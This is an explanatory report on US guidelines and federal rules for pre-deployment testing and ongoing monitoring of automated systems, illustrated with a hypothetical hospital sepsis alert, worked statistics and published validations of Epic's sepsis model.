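# Safety Monitoring and Pre-Deployment Risk Mitigation for Automated Systems: US Voluntary Guidelines and Mandatory Testing

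## What the US guidelines ask for, and whom they bind

Safety monitoring and pre-deployment risk mitigation are the practices of testing an automated system before use, reducing the risks found, and continuing to measure the system for as long as it runs. An *automated system* is software that makes or materially shapes decisions or actions affecting people. It need not use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. A spreadsheet formula that ranks applicants for public housing is an automated system, and so is a chatbot that settles insurance claims. Most of what US officials have written about these practices consists of *voluntary guidelines*, which are official texts or pledges that recommend practices without creating a legal duty to follow them.

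Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff first run it on the records of past patients and count the sepsis cases it misses and the other patients it wrongly flags. This is *pre-deployment testing*, measuring how a system performs and fails before its real use begins. If there are too many false alarms, the hospital might have a nurse check each alert before it reaches a doctor. This is a *mitigation*, a change to a system, or to how people use it, that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Once the software is in use, staff repeat the counts every month and switch it off if the counts reach a limit they set beforehand. This is *ongoing monitoring*, repeated measurement of a system in use, with set limits that trigger action.

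The White House cited a sepsis model that went wrong in this way, a proprietary system running at hundreds of hospitals. An independent study found that its predictions were worse than its designer had claimed. Its false alerts also caused "alert fatigue", in which staff begin to ignore alarms that are usually wrong.

A system that performs well before release may not perform well afterward. Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, the federal standards institute, explained that monitoring is needed to confirm that a system works reliably in real conditions and to catch unforeseen outputs and drift. Drift is a change in a system's inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes, that can degrade performance. They also described best practices, validated methods and a common vocabulary for monitoring as still at an early stage, so anyone who starts this work today has to settle many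 details alone.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

In October 2022, President Biden's Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which contains five principles and a technical companion. The White House offered the companion as a reference for people who build, use, evaluate or make policy on automated systems, and for people affected by them. The first principle, "Safe and Effective Systems", covers work on a system from the first consultation to the last report.

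Developers should first consult the communities that a system will affect and experts in the subject, civil rights and privacy, preferably before they introduce the system or make a large change to it. They should record the concerns raised and reconsider the system in light of them. Companies may keep pre-launch consultations confidential, and police or national security agencies may limit theirs. For the hospital, this could mean a few meetings with ward nurses and patients' groups, and a log of each objection and the decision made on it.

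The expectations for testing are more exacting. Test conditions should be as close as possible to real use, and a new site may need a new test, so a vendor's figures from another hospital would not be enough. Testers should examine the people who work with the system as well as the software, and should do some of the testing by hand. In one of the White House's examples, a company put AI cameras in its delivery vans to rate its drivers' safety. The cameras penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost bonuses as a result. A trial in ordinary traffic would very likely have exposed the fault.

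Testers should then compare the results with the existing procedure, which is often carried out by people. The system has to at least match existing human performance before release and for as long as it is in use. This rule is useful because it forces someone to measure how well the existing procedure works, which many organizations have never done. It also sets a low bar wherever that procedure is bad. Testing must allow for a decision not to deploy.

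Developers should start identifying and mitigating risks before release and continue afterward. They should look for deliberate misuse and for effects on people's rights, opportunities and access, including effects on people who never use the system. High-impact risks should get proportionate attention. If a system unintentionally endangers people's safety, nobody should use it until the risk is mitigated. A launched system may need major changes or a rollback to an earlier working version or to the manual procedure. Lost-item trackers show how hard a late fix can be. Stalkers used them to follow people who were not the manufacturer's customers. After release, the manufacturer added phone alerts and an occasional noise, but not every phone could receive the alerts, and the danger remained.

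Ongoing monitoring should last for the lifespan of the system. It includes continuous evaluation of performance and harms, recalibration or retraining where necessary, and a working fallback. People should also do some monitoring by hand, in case the automated monitors fail. Most importantly, the organization should test the accuracy of the system's predictions and not rely only on an operator's opinion. For example, a nurse may accept a false alert or dismiss a correct one, so the hospital has to compare alerts with the diagnoses that doctors later confirm. These verified outcomes are known as *ground truth*.

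Reused data can make that comparison misleading. In another of the White House's examples, an algorithm for deploying police kept sending officers to neighborhoods they already visited regularly, even when crime was not highest there, because its new predictions relied on data from earlier arrests and predictions. Such a system could look accurate for years if it were judged by arrests. Developers should therefore track data that come from earlier model outputs, and document why each kind of data is appropriate to the task.

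The remaining expectations concern who answers for the system and who may check it:

- For organizational oversight, specific people should hold responsibility, at a level high enough to decide promptly on money, mitigation, incident response and rollback. At the hospital that is more likely the chief medical officer than the manager of the software project.
- For independent evaluation, outside researchers, journalists, auditors and others should get timely and unfiltered access to the version that is ready for deployment. The developer should not be able to revoke access without a reasonable and verified justification, so a contract that let a vendor cut off a researcher over an embarrassing result would fall short.
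- For reporting, the organization should regularly publish, in plain language and in machine-readable form, how the system works, what data went into it, what the consultation raised, error rates overall and for each demographic group, how often monitoring takes place, and what anyone did about the results. Where law, security or intellectual property prevents publication, the White House wanted the information to go to oversight bodies and to officers charged with protecting people's rights.

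The principle gives no numbers. Performance should not fall below "an acceptable level", which the White House left to later standards for each sector to define. An outsider can use the principle to judge whether the hospital tested its software, compared it with its doctors and named someone responsible for it, but not whether a given rate of missed cases is tolerable.

The Blueprint never had legal force. The published document carried a notice that it was non-binding and was not US government policy. It is not current policy either, and the copy now online is archived under a banner that describes it as historical material "frozen in time". It remains useful as a list of steps, and people still borrow from it.

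### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's framework has lasted better. Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview. NIST released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines an AI system as a machine-based or engineered system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. It defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, so a rare failure that kills a patient can rank above a common one that wastes a minute.

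The working part is a set of 72 outcomes, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Governing means putting policies, roles and accountability in place across the organization. A concrete first step is to inventory every AI system in use, because an organization cannot monitor software it does not know it has.

Mapping establishes the context in which a system will work. The hospital would write down the software's intended purpose, its users, its setting (for example, adults on general wards rather than children in intensive care) and the harm an error could do. By the end of this stage, the hospital should know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead.

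Measuring means testing and tracking the risks found in mapping. NIST asks organizations to run the system under conditions similar to those of its deployment and to document the results. It also asks them to record the risks they will not or cannot measure, which test reports often omit.

The manage function covers acting on the results. NIST asks for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. In practice, the hospital would give a named person on each shift the authority to turn the software off, and would rehearse doing it.

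Governance runs through the other three functions. Once governance is in place, NIST expects most users to start with mapping. After that, they may take the functions in any order and repeat them. They may also choose only some of the outcomes. NIST describes the actions as neither a checklist nor necessarily an ordered set of steps. In its Playbook, a companion volume of suggested actions, NIST invites organizations to borrow "as many – or as few" as suit them. A company can therefore truthfully claim to use the framework after adopting a handful of the 72 outcomes, so a buyer or auditor should ask which ones it adopted.

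The NIST framework and the Blueprint recommend most of the same steps, including testing in realistic conditions, monitoring in use and the option of not deploying, but they differ on the standard a system has to meet. The Blueprint calls for a system to at least match existing human performance. The NIST framework calls for the remaining risk to stay within the organization's "risk tolerance", which the organization sets itself. This makes the framework usable by anyone from a bank to a school district, but a firm that tolerates high risk can satisfy it and still run a dangerous system.

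### Whether NIST has revised the framework

NIST issued no new version of the framework in 2025, although the White House told it to in the AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. The revision was to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes at the head of the current text. NIST supplemented the core document with a profile for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in July 2024 and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure on April 7, 2026. The framework's main page lists both.

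NIST (2026) released a draft of the revision, version 2.0, for public comment on December 9, 2026. The draft has a new name, the SI Risk Management Framework. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order of September 29, 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out that November that the order leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged. The illustration in NIST's announcement still shows govern, map, measure and manage. Version 1.0 is the latest finished text until NIST finalizes the draft, so a contract or policy that cites "the NIST framework" is clearer if it gives the version number.

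### The 2023 company commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House also announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models before release, with outside experts taking part, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft, to give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities, and to give users a way to tell when audio or images came from AI. Finally, they agreed to publish their models' capabilities and limitations, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change.

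Most of these promises applied only to generative models more powerful than the best of mid-2023, so they did not cover the hospital's sepsis software. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The document did not provide for an inspector or penalties.

### Who has to comply

One major US text on the subject, Memorandum M-25-21, binds federal agencies but not private firms. Issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, it requires agencies to follow minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. A company that sells software to an agency may have to meet the same requirements under its contract, but the duty under the memorandum is the agency's. A private hospital that buys the sepsis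 software has no duty under M-25-21.

Supervisors can give guidance some weight even where it is not law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI. Its components include testing and performance monitoring (OCC, 2026). A bank that expects an examiner to ask about its monitoring has a practical reason to monitor its AI systems.

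The newest federal texts, which concern the most capable models, are voluntary too. Executive Order 14409 deals with government review of these models before release. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing them in August 2026 but had not made it public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An accord with AI companies followed in September. At its unveiling, the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), released in October, lists ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents, systems that act on their own, exceed their instructions. The government bodies that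 wrote it include NIST's AI testing center (now called CAISSI, long known as CAISI), the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency.

| Text | Date | Addressee | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | October 2022 | Anyone who builds, uses or evaluates automated systems | No | Archived; not current policy |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | January 2023 | Organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | No | Latest final version; draft 2.0 open for comment |
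| White House company commitments | July 2023 | Seven AI companies at first, later 16 | No | Historical |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | April 2025 | Federal agencies | Yes for agencies, no for private firms | In force |
| Frontier-model testing framework | August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | No | Final, but unpublished when CBS News reported on it |
| White House accord | September 2026 | AI companies that signed | No | Current |
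| Key practices of NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026 | Organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents | No | Current |

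## Deciding how much scrutiny a system needs and listing its risks

Few organizations have the resources to test all their software as thoroughly as they would test a sepsis alert, so they first have to decide which systems need that much testing. Federal agencies use a definition from OMB's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), and private organizations can use it too.

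It covers AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights and privacy; access to things like housing, credit, jobs and government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; or strategic assets such as classified information.

OMB presumes that AI in 15 categories is high-impact. These categories include benefit decisions, federal hiring, identification of criminal suspects, vehicles that could seriously injure someone and, in health care, patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. A sepsis alert at a veterans' hospital would fall under health care. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official has to document the decision for the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can reverse it at any time.

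Friedler and Selbst (2025) traced the high-impact category to a Biden-era memo of March 2024 in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*. That memo drew on the Blueprint and labeled "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI separately. They found that the merged category covers largely the same systems, although election systems and many uses in education are no longer on the presumed list. An agency can still classify those as high-impact under the general definition.

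Simple software can qualify. Friedler and Selbst pointed to a Veterans Affairs health risk score that uses logistic regression, a basic statistical method. But OMB excludes software that only follows rules written by people. M-25-21 therefore doesn't cover a spreadsheet that ranks housing applicants if officials chose its weights by hand, but may cover it if a regression produced them. How the weights were chosen makes no difference to the applicants, so a private organization that borrows the definition would do better to drop the exclusion.

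### Two hiring tools and the words "principal basis"

Most disputes are about how much a decision depends on the AI's output. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, works through several cases in its memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). Two of them show where the cutoff is.

One tool searches an applicant's documents, summarizes the evidence for each job requirement and links each statement to its source. An official then reads the whole file, makes the decision and justifies it using the documents. OPM would generally not call this use high-impact, because the reasons for the decision come from the official's own review.

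The other tool gives each applicant a score that nobody can trace to the agency's scoring plan or to the applicant's answers. An official certifies the ranking, but OPM would still treat this use as high-impact because the decision has no justification apart from the score.

OPM described the test as "functional, not formal". If officials start approving the summaries without opening the files, the summarizing tool becomes high-impact too, even though the software has not changed. An agency could check for this by having officials decide a sample of applications without the AI's output and comparing the results. OPM's interpretations are not official OMB determinations, and each agency makes its own determinations.

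Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still escape the safeguards. Friedler, who worked on the Biden-era policy, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that high-impact AI usually informs a person, so it is hard to tell whether its output is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. That test would cover many harmless tools but leave less room for evasion.

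A careful hospital would treat the sepsis alert as high-impact, though the wording leaves room to argue otherwise. A doctor examines every patient the alert flags, so a hospital could argue that the examination is the basis for treatment. But other patients may go unexamined only because the alert didn't flag them. OMB recognizes this kind of risk elsewhere in M-25-21, where it notes that software can silently decline to act.

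### What the label requires

An agency that uses high-impact AI has to follow seven minimum practices:

- Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and prepare a plan for mitigating the risks. If the vendor will not share its code or data, the agency can query the product and observe the outputs, or send the vendor test data and get the results.
- Complete an impact assessment before deployment and keep it up to date.
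- Monitor performance and harms, including those that come from changes in the system, its data or its setting.
- Train operators on the specific system, and repeat the training periodically.
- Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

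Since April 2026, an agency that does not follow these practices for a high-impact use has had to safely stop using the AI, unless one of OMB's two exceptions applies.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies and tracks them. People should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the minimum practices still apply "where practicable". OMB did not set numerical limits on scale or duration. A three-month pilot at one hospital would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a two-year pilot at ten hospitals would.

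A waiver exempts a specific application from one or more practices. To grant one, the Chief AI Officer must find in a written risk assessment that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary.

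Agencies seldom use waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived independent review of a document-search tool. The tool did not need the waiver because the department classified it as not high-impact. Waivers are likely rare in part because it is easier to decide that a system is not high-impact.

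### How a system can escape the duties

In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed an AI tool that would recommend which reports staff should deal with first in a backlog about the safety of children released from its refugee office's care. HHS labeled the tool safety-impacting. Its 2025 inventory listed a very similar tool but described it as extracting data and checking that forms were complete, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. HHS presumed this tool was high-impact but then determined it was not, because its outputs were not a principal basis for decisions.

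This may be a fair description of a tool that no longer ranks reports, but outsiders will find it hard to tell because the justifications in the HHS inventory are about two sentences long. A reviewer should ask what changed in the software or in the way staff use it, since changing only the description leaves the risk the same.

The Department of Homeland Security explained some of its changes less fully, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier answers about risk management. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a license-plate tool back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025. The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, moved a screening tool into the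 high-impact category.

A downgrade can also reduce what the public learns. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies must answer the inventory's questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for fully deployed high-impact uses. Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, according to Government Executive (2026). FedScoop counted another 110 that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, or about one for every four that kept the label.

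### An impact assessment for a sepsis alert

A hypothetical hospital group has 20,000 admissions a year, 1,000 of which involve sepsis. Although it is private, it chooses to follow OMB's outline for an impact assessment. It adds some early steps from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), which the Australian government wrote for its own departments.

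**Purpose and expected benefit.** Under the Australian guidance, the hospital should state the problem without mentioning AI. Here, staff recognize 350 of the 1,000 sepsis cases too late for early treatment. The hospital should next consider alternatives without AI, such as a nurse's checklist on every shift, which might be cheaper and more reliable.

The hospital only then considers the vendor's promise of 80% *sensitivity*, the share of real cases that a system detects. An alert counts as a detection only if it comes in time to help. The hospital sets a minimum of 70%, five percentage points above usual care, because it does not think a smaller gain would justify the extra work.

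That work depends on the *false-positive rate*, the share of non-cases that a system wrongly flags. If the rate is 10% and the software gives at most one alert per admission, staff would get 1,900 false alerts a year from the 19,000 admissions without sepsis.

| | Cases found in time | Cases missed or found late | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 650 | 350 | Not yet measured | Not yet measured |
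| Alert at the hospital's floor | 700 | 300 | 1,900 | 27% |
| Alert at the vendor's promise | 800 | 200 | 1,900 | 30% |

Even if the vendor is right, only 800 of the 2,700 alerts would be correct, or about 30%. This often surprises buyers, who may take a 10% false-positive rate to mean that 10% of alerts are false. The share of correct alerts falls where sepsis is rarer, to about 14% on a ward where 2% of patients have it rather than 5%.

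**Data.** OMB asks for a summary of the data used to design, train, test and operate the system, including whether the data suit its purpose. The hospital should find out which patients the vendor trained on, how it defined sepsis, and whether laboratory results arrive quickly enough to be useful. If the software uses antibiotic orders as an input, it may only be detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The hospital should check privacy separately, including whether the vendor keeps patient records. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by Congress's watchdog, OMB's guidance does not fully address the major privacy risks.

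**Some people affected by a system do not use it.** Nurses and doctors use the alert, but patients bear most of its consequences. A false alert may lead to unnecessary blood tests or antibiotics for one patient, and a longer wait for another while the nurse responds. The Australian guidance suggests a workshop to identify people the system affects directly or indirectly. Patients' groups would be useful participants.

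**Foreseeable misuse.** OMB warns about deliberate manipulation and about using AI for unintended purposes. In a hospital, unintended use is more likely. A manager short of intensive-care beds might give them to the patients with the highest sepsis scores, although nobody has tested the score for that purpose. Busy nurses might also skip routine checks on patients without an alert.

**Severity and likelihood.** The hospital rates how bad each harm would be and how often it would happen, first with existing safeguards only and then with the planned mitigations. The Australian guidance calls the first rating *inherent risk* and the second *residual risk*. A missed case can kill, while most false alerts take up a few minutes, so 200 missed cases matter more than 1,900 false alerts. But false alerts can also lead to missed cases, because staff who get too many may start to ignore real ones (alert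 fatigue).

Likelihood also depends on what staff do. If they keep doing their usual checks and respond to every alert, an alert that detects cases at the vendor's promised rate would add 150 to 350 timely detections a year, depending on how many of those cases staff would have found anyway. If they rely on the alert alone, they could miss up to 200 cases that they would have caught without it. OMB also asks about the effects of not using AI. Here, about 350 patients a year would continue to get treatment late.

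OMB requires a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. The reviewer's comments must go to the person who accepts the remaining risk, and that person must sign. OMB wants this responsibility to sit at the "lowest appropriate level", preferably with an official who answers for the results. For a system that can contribute to a death, the hospital chooses its chief medical officer. The assessment also records costs and savings and sets dates for reassessment, and another reassessment is due after any significant modification.

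### The risk list

The hospital can now reduce the assessment to a list short enough for people to use. The limits in the list are chosen for this example, and another hospital might reasonably pick different ones. When a figure crosses its limit, the owner must investigate and has the authority to switch the alert off.

| Risk | Severity and likelihood | Owner | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert misses sepsis or comes too late | Possible death; 200 cases a year at the promised rate | Chief medical officer | Sensitivity below 70% |
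| Staff tire of false alerts and ignore real ones | Late treatment; likely with 1,900 false alerts a year | Chief nursing officer | False-positive rate above 12% |
| The alert works worse for some patients | Possible death; unknown before testing | Director of quality | Sensitivity below 70% in any patient group with at least 100 cases |
| Staff treat silence as an all-clear | Late treatment; likely on busy wards | Head of ward nursing | More than 2 skipped checks in a monthly sample of 100 patients without alerts |
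| Managers use the score to allocate beds | Denial of care; unlikely but hard to notice | Director of intensive care | One confirmed case |
| The software stops sending alerts | Late treatment; perhaps a few times a year | Chief information officer | Any outage longer than 30 minutes |

A weaker entry than the row on missed cases would read, "The model may be inaccurate. The project team will monitor performance." This describes the harm too vaguely for anyone to tell whether it has happened. The project team may disband after launch, which would leave no one responsible for the risk. The entry also sets no limit that would trigger action, so the team could watch sensitivity fall from 80% to 55% and still comply with it.

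Federal agencies have also produced weak lists of risks. GAO examined their assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, such as communications networks and emergency services. According to FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government’s AI risk assessments, watchdog says*, 16 of the 17 assessments considered potential risks, but none measured both the size of a harm and its probability. GAO found that, as a result, no agency had fully matched its mitigations to its risks.

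A numerical limit can be too loose to catch poor performance. With a floor of 50%, the hospital's alert could do worse than usual care for years without falling below it.

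## Testing before deployment and acting on the result

Someone should measure the alert against the limits on the hospital's risk list before the alert affects a patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) noted in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients.

### Five test designs, from weakest to strongest

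The cheapest test uses past data. A hospital runs the software on old records without the outcomes, then counts how many of its results were right and wrong. Danish researchers tested a commercial mammography system this way in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. They ran it on screening mammograms from 2014 to 2018 and checked its results against biopsies and two years of follow-up. This put no patients at risk, but the researchers had to leave out about 5% of the 272,008 mammograms because the image data were inadequate, and in a working clinic somebody still has to read those.

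Testing on old records can make software look better than it is in other ways. A blood result dated 8:00 may not have reached the ward until 9:30. The vendor may also have trained the software on the same records the hospital is using to test it.

Testing the software on data from a site the developer never used avoids reusing training records. It also shows whether the software learned something general about sepsis or only patterns specific to the hospitals it was trained on. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison across hospitals, Epic Systems' widely used sepsis model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. This kind of test still relies on old records, though, and nobody responds to the alerts.

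In silent running, the software runs on live data alongside current practice, but staff don't see its output. This exposes late laboratory results, missing inputs and outages. When the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study switched to a new version of Epic's model, they kept the old version running silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients.

Running a model silently also keeps its alerts from affecting the data used to judge its accuracy. Doctors who see an alert may order cultures and antibiotics in response. Researchers often use those orders to decide who had sepsis, so an alert can make a patient more likely to be counted as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that this could have inflated their results for the new version, because their study began after it went live. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals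 depended on the alerts for care. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch, which is some reassurance.

Silent running can't show how staff will react. For that, the hospital needs a staged trial, in which a few wards get real alerts. Within weeks it would learn whether nurses respond at three in the morning and whether they are starting to ignore the alerts. But comparisons can mislead, because wards that volunteer may be better run than the others, and a bad flu season can make any new tool look worse. If the hospital draws lots for the order in which wards start, the wards still waiting become a fair comparison group at little extra cost.

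A randomized trial randomly assigns patients or wards to get the system, so a difference in outcomes is unlikely to have another cause. It is the best way to find out whether patients do better, but it can miss rare harms, problems that appear after the trial ends, and anything specific to hospitals that did not take part.

Most organizations will combine these designs. The hospital could sensibly start with its own past records, then do a silent run, then a staged trial. It would also look for randomized trials run by others, and the arithmetic below shows why.

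### Testing the staff along with the software

Suppose the alert detects 80% of sepsis cases in time, but nurses act promptly on only three-quarters of its alerts. If the nurses have also stopped looking for sepsis themselves, the ward now catches 60% of cases in time (0.80 × 0.75), down from 65% before it bought the software. A test of the software alone would have shown 80%. The test therefore has to include the people who will use the system, on an ordinary shift with their ordinary workload, rather than enthusiasts from the project team.

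The baseline that software is compared against needs as much care as the software itself. In the Danish data, the first radiologist to read a mammogram detected 63.7% of cancers, while the full procedure, with two readers and a third opinion when they disagreed, detected 73.9%. A product with 70% sensitivity would detect more cancers than the first reader but fewer than the full procedure, which is what patients get. A buyer should ask which of the two a vendor used as its baseline.

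A fair test compares the sepsis alert with staff on the same patients at the same time. For each confirmed case in the silent run, the hospital records when the alert would have fired and when staff first acted, because even a correct alert is useless if it arrives after the antibiotics. Wong and colleagues did this, using the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test as the sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. When the new version caught a case, it did so a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors, depending on the site.

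A test result also depends on how the system is used. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined three prospective trials but advised readers not to use the combined figure, because the trials addressed different questions. In one trial, AI replaced one of two radiologists, while in another it assisted a radiologist who read alone. A clinic that uses the same software in some other way cannot assume it will get the same result.

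### How many cases the test needs

The hospital's floor is 70% sensitivity, and the vendor promises 80%. The hospital could make two mistakes. It could pass an alert whose true sensitivity is only 70%, and it accepts a 5% chance of that. It could also fail an alert that really does reach 80%, and it accepts a 20% chance of that, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of sepsis cases it needs is then

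(1.645 × √(0.70 × 0.30) + 0.842 × √(0.80 × 0.20))² ÷ (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 119

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve with 5% and 20% of the area above them. Since 5% of admissions involve sepsis, collecting 119 cases takes about 2,400 admissions, or a little over six weeks, plus the time doctors need to confirm the diagnoses.

To pass, the alert has to catch at least 92 of the 119 cases (77%) in time. The pass mark is well above 70% because an alert with a true sensitivity of 65% would reach 70% by luck about one time in eight.

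The required number of cases rises steeply as the promised sensitivity gets closer to the minimum acceptable level. If the alert's true sensitivity were 75%, the hospital would need about 500 cases, which would take six months to collect. Measuring performance within each patient group is harder. A group that accounts for a tenth of sepsis cases would contribute only about 12 in six weeks, and reaching 119 would take 14 months. The hospital can't determine before launch whether the alert works equally well for all groups, so it should say so in the test report and keep counting cases after launch.

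False alerts are much easier to measure because about 2,280 of the 2,400 admissions won't involve sepsis. That is enough to estimate a false-positive rate of 10% to within about 1.2 percentage points.

An effect on deaths is harder to test. About 10% of the sepsis patients in Wong and colleagues' study died in the hospital. A randomized trial would need roughly 5,000 sepsis cases to show, with the same error rates, that an alert cuts this to 8%. This hospital would take five years to see that many cases, so it has to rely on larger trials for evidence about survival.

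### When the test finds no failures

Some failures, such as an alert attached to the wrong patient's record, are so serious that the hospital hopes to see none. If each admission has a probability *p* of such a failure, the chance of getting through *n* admissions without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* admissions without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*.

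After 2,400 clean admissions, the failure rate could therefore be as high as 1 in 800, or 25 patients a year. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or a year and a half of admissions. If one failure occurs, the test needs about 47,000 trials.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so running the same 300 records 100 times does not count as 30,000 trials. For a technical fault like the mismatched record, the hospital can run 30,000 trials in a weekend by sending varied simulated admissions through a test copy of its record system. The effects of fatigue on nurses are harder to simulate.

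### A sepsis model that fell short of its developer's figures

In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the sepsis model that the White House cited. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan.

The researchers measured accuracy by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 at Michigan.

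The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, or 67%. It still produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations, and only about one alert in eight was correct. It identified just 183 patients, or 7% of those with sepsis, whom doctors had not already treated in time. Given these results, the hypothetical hospital would have rejected the model within weeks.

Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he thought too imprecise to matter to patients. Tests done in good faith can disagree when they use different definitions, so a buyer should settle the definition before looking at any results, and doctors rather than the billing department should choose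 it.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* supports the Michigan result. It pooled three studies with over 900,000 patients or visits and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

Epic released a revised version in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own records. Across 227,091 hospital visits, including emergency visits, Wong and colleagues found that the revision beat the original at all four health systems, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. That is a real improvement, and outside testing probably deserves some of the credit. But the results varied widely by site. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would detect 60% of cases:

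| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss far more than 40% of its cases. Even at 60% sensitivity, Michigan would exceed the hypothetical hospital's 12% limit on false alerts, and lowering the threshold to reach 70% sensitivity would cause more false alerts. MetroHealth would have room to lower its threshold, so the same product could reasonably pass there and fail at Michigan.

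On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of care if the patient had no blood count yet, and left out anyone who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, though doctors may well recognize many of them on arrival without the model.

There is also no single right way to count alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model on 31,951 hospitalizations. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately, which is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift. The second method also produced about 24 false alerts for each correct one. Since the hospital's plan allows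 at most one alert per admission, the hospital should test the software with that limit on.

In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the original version.

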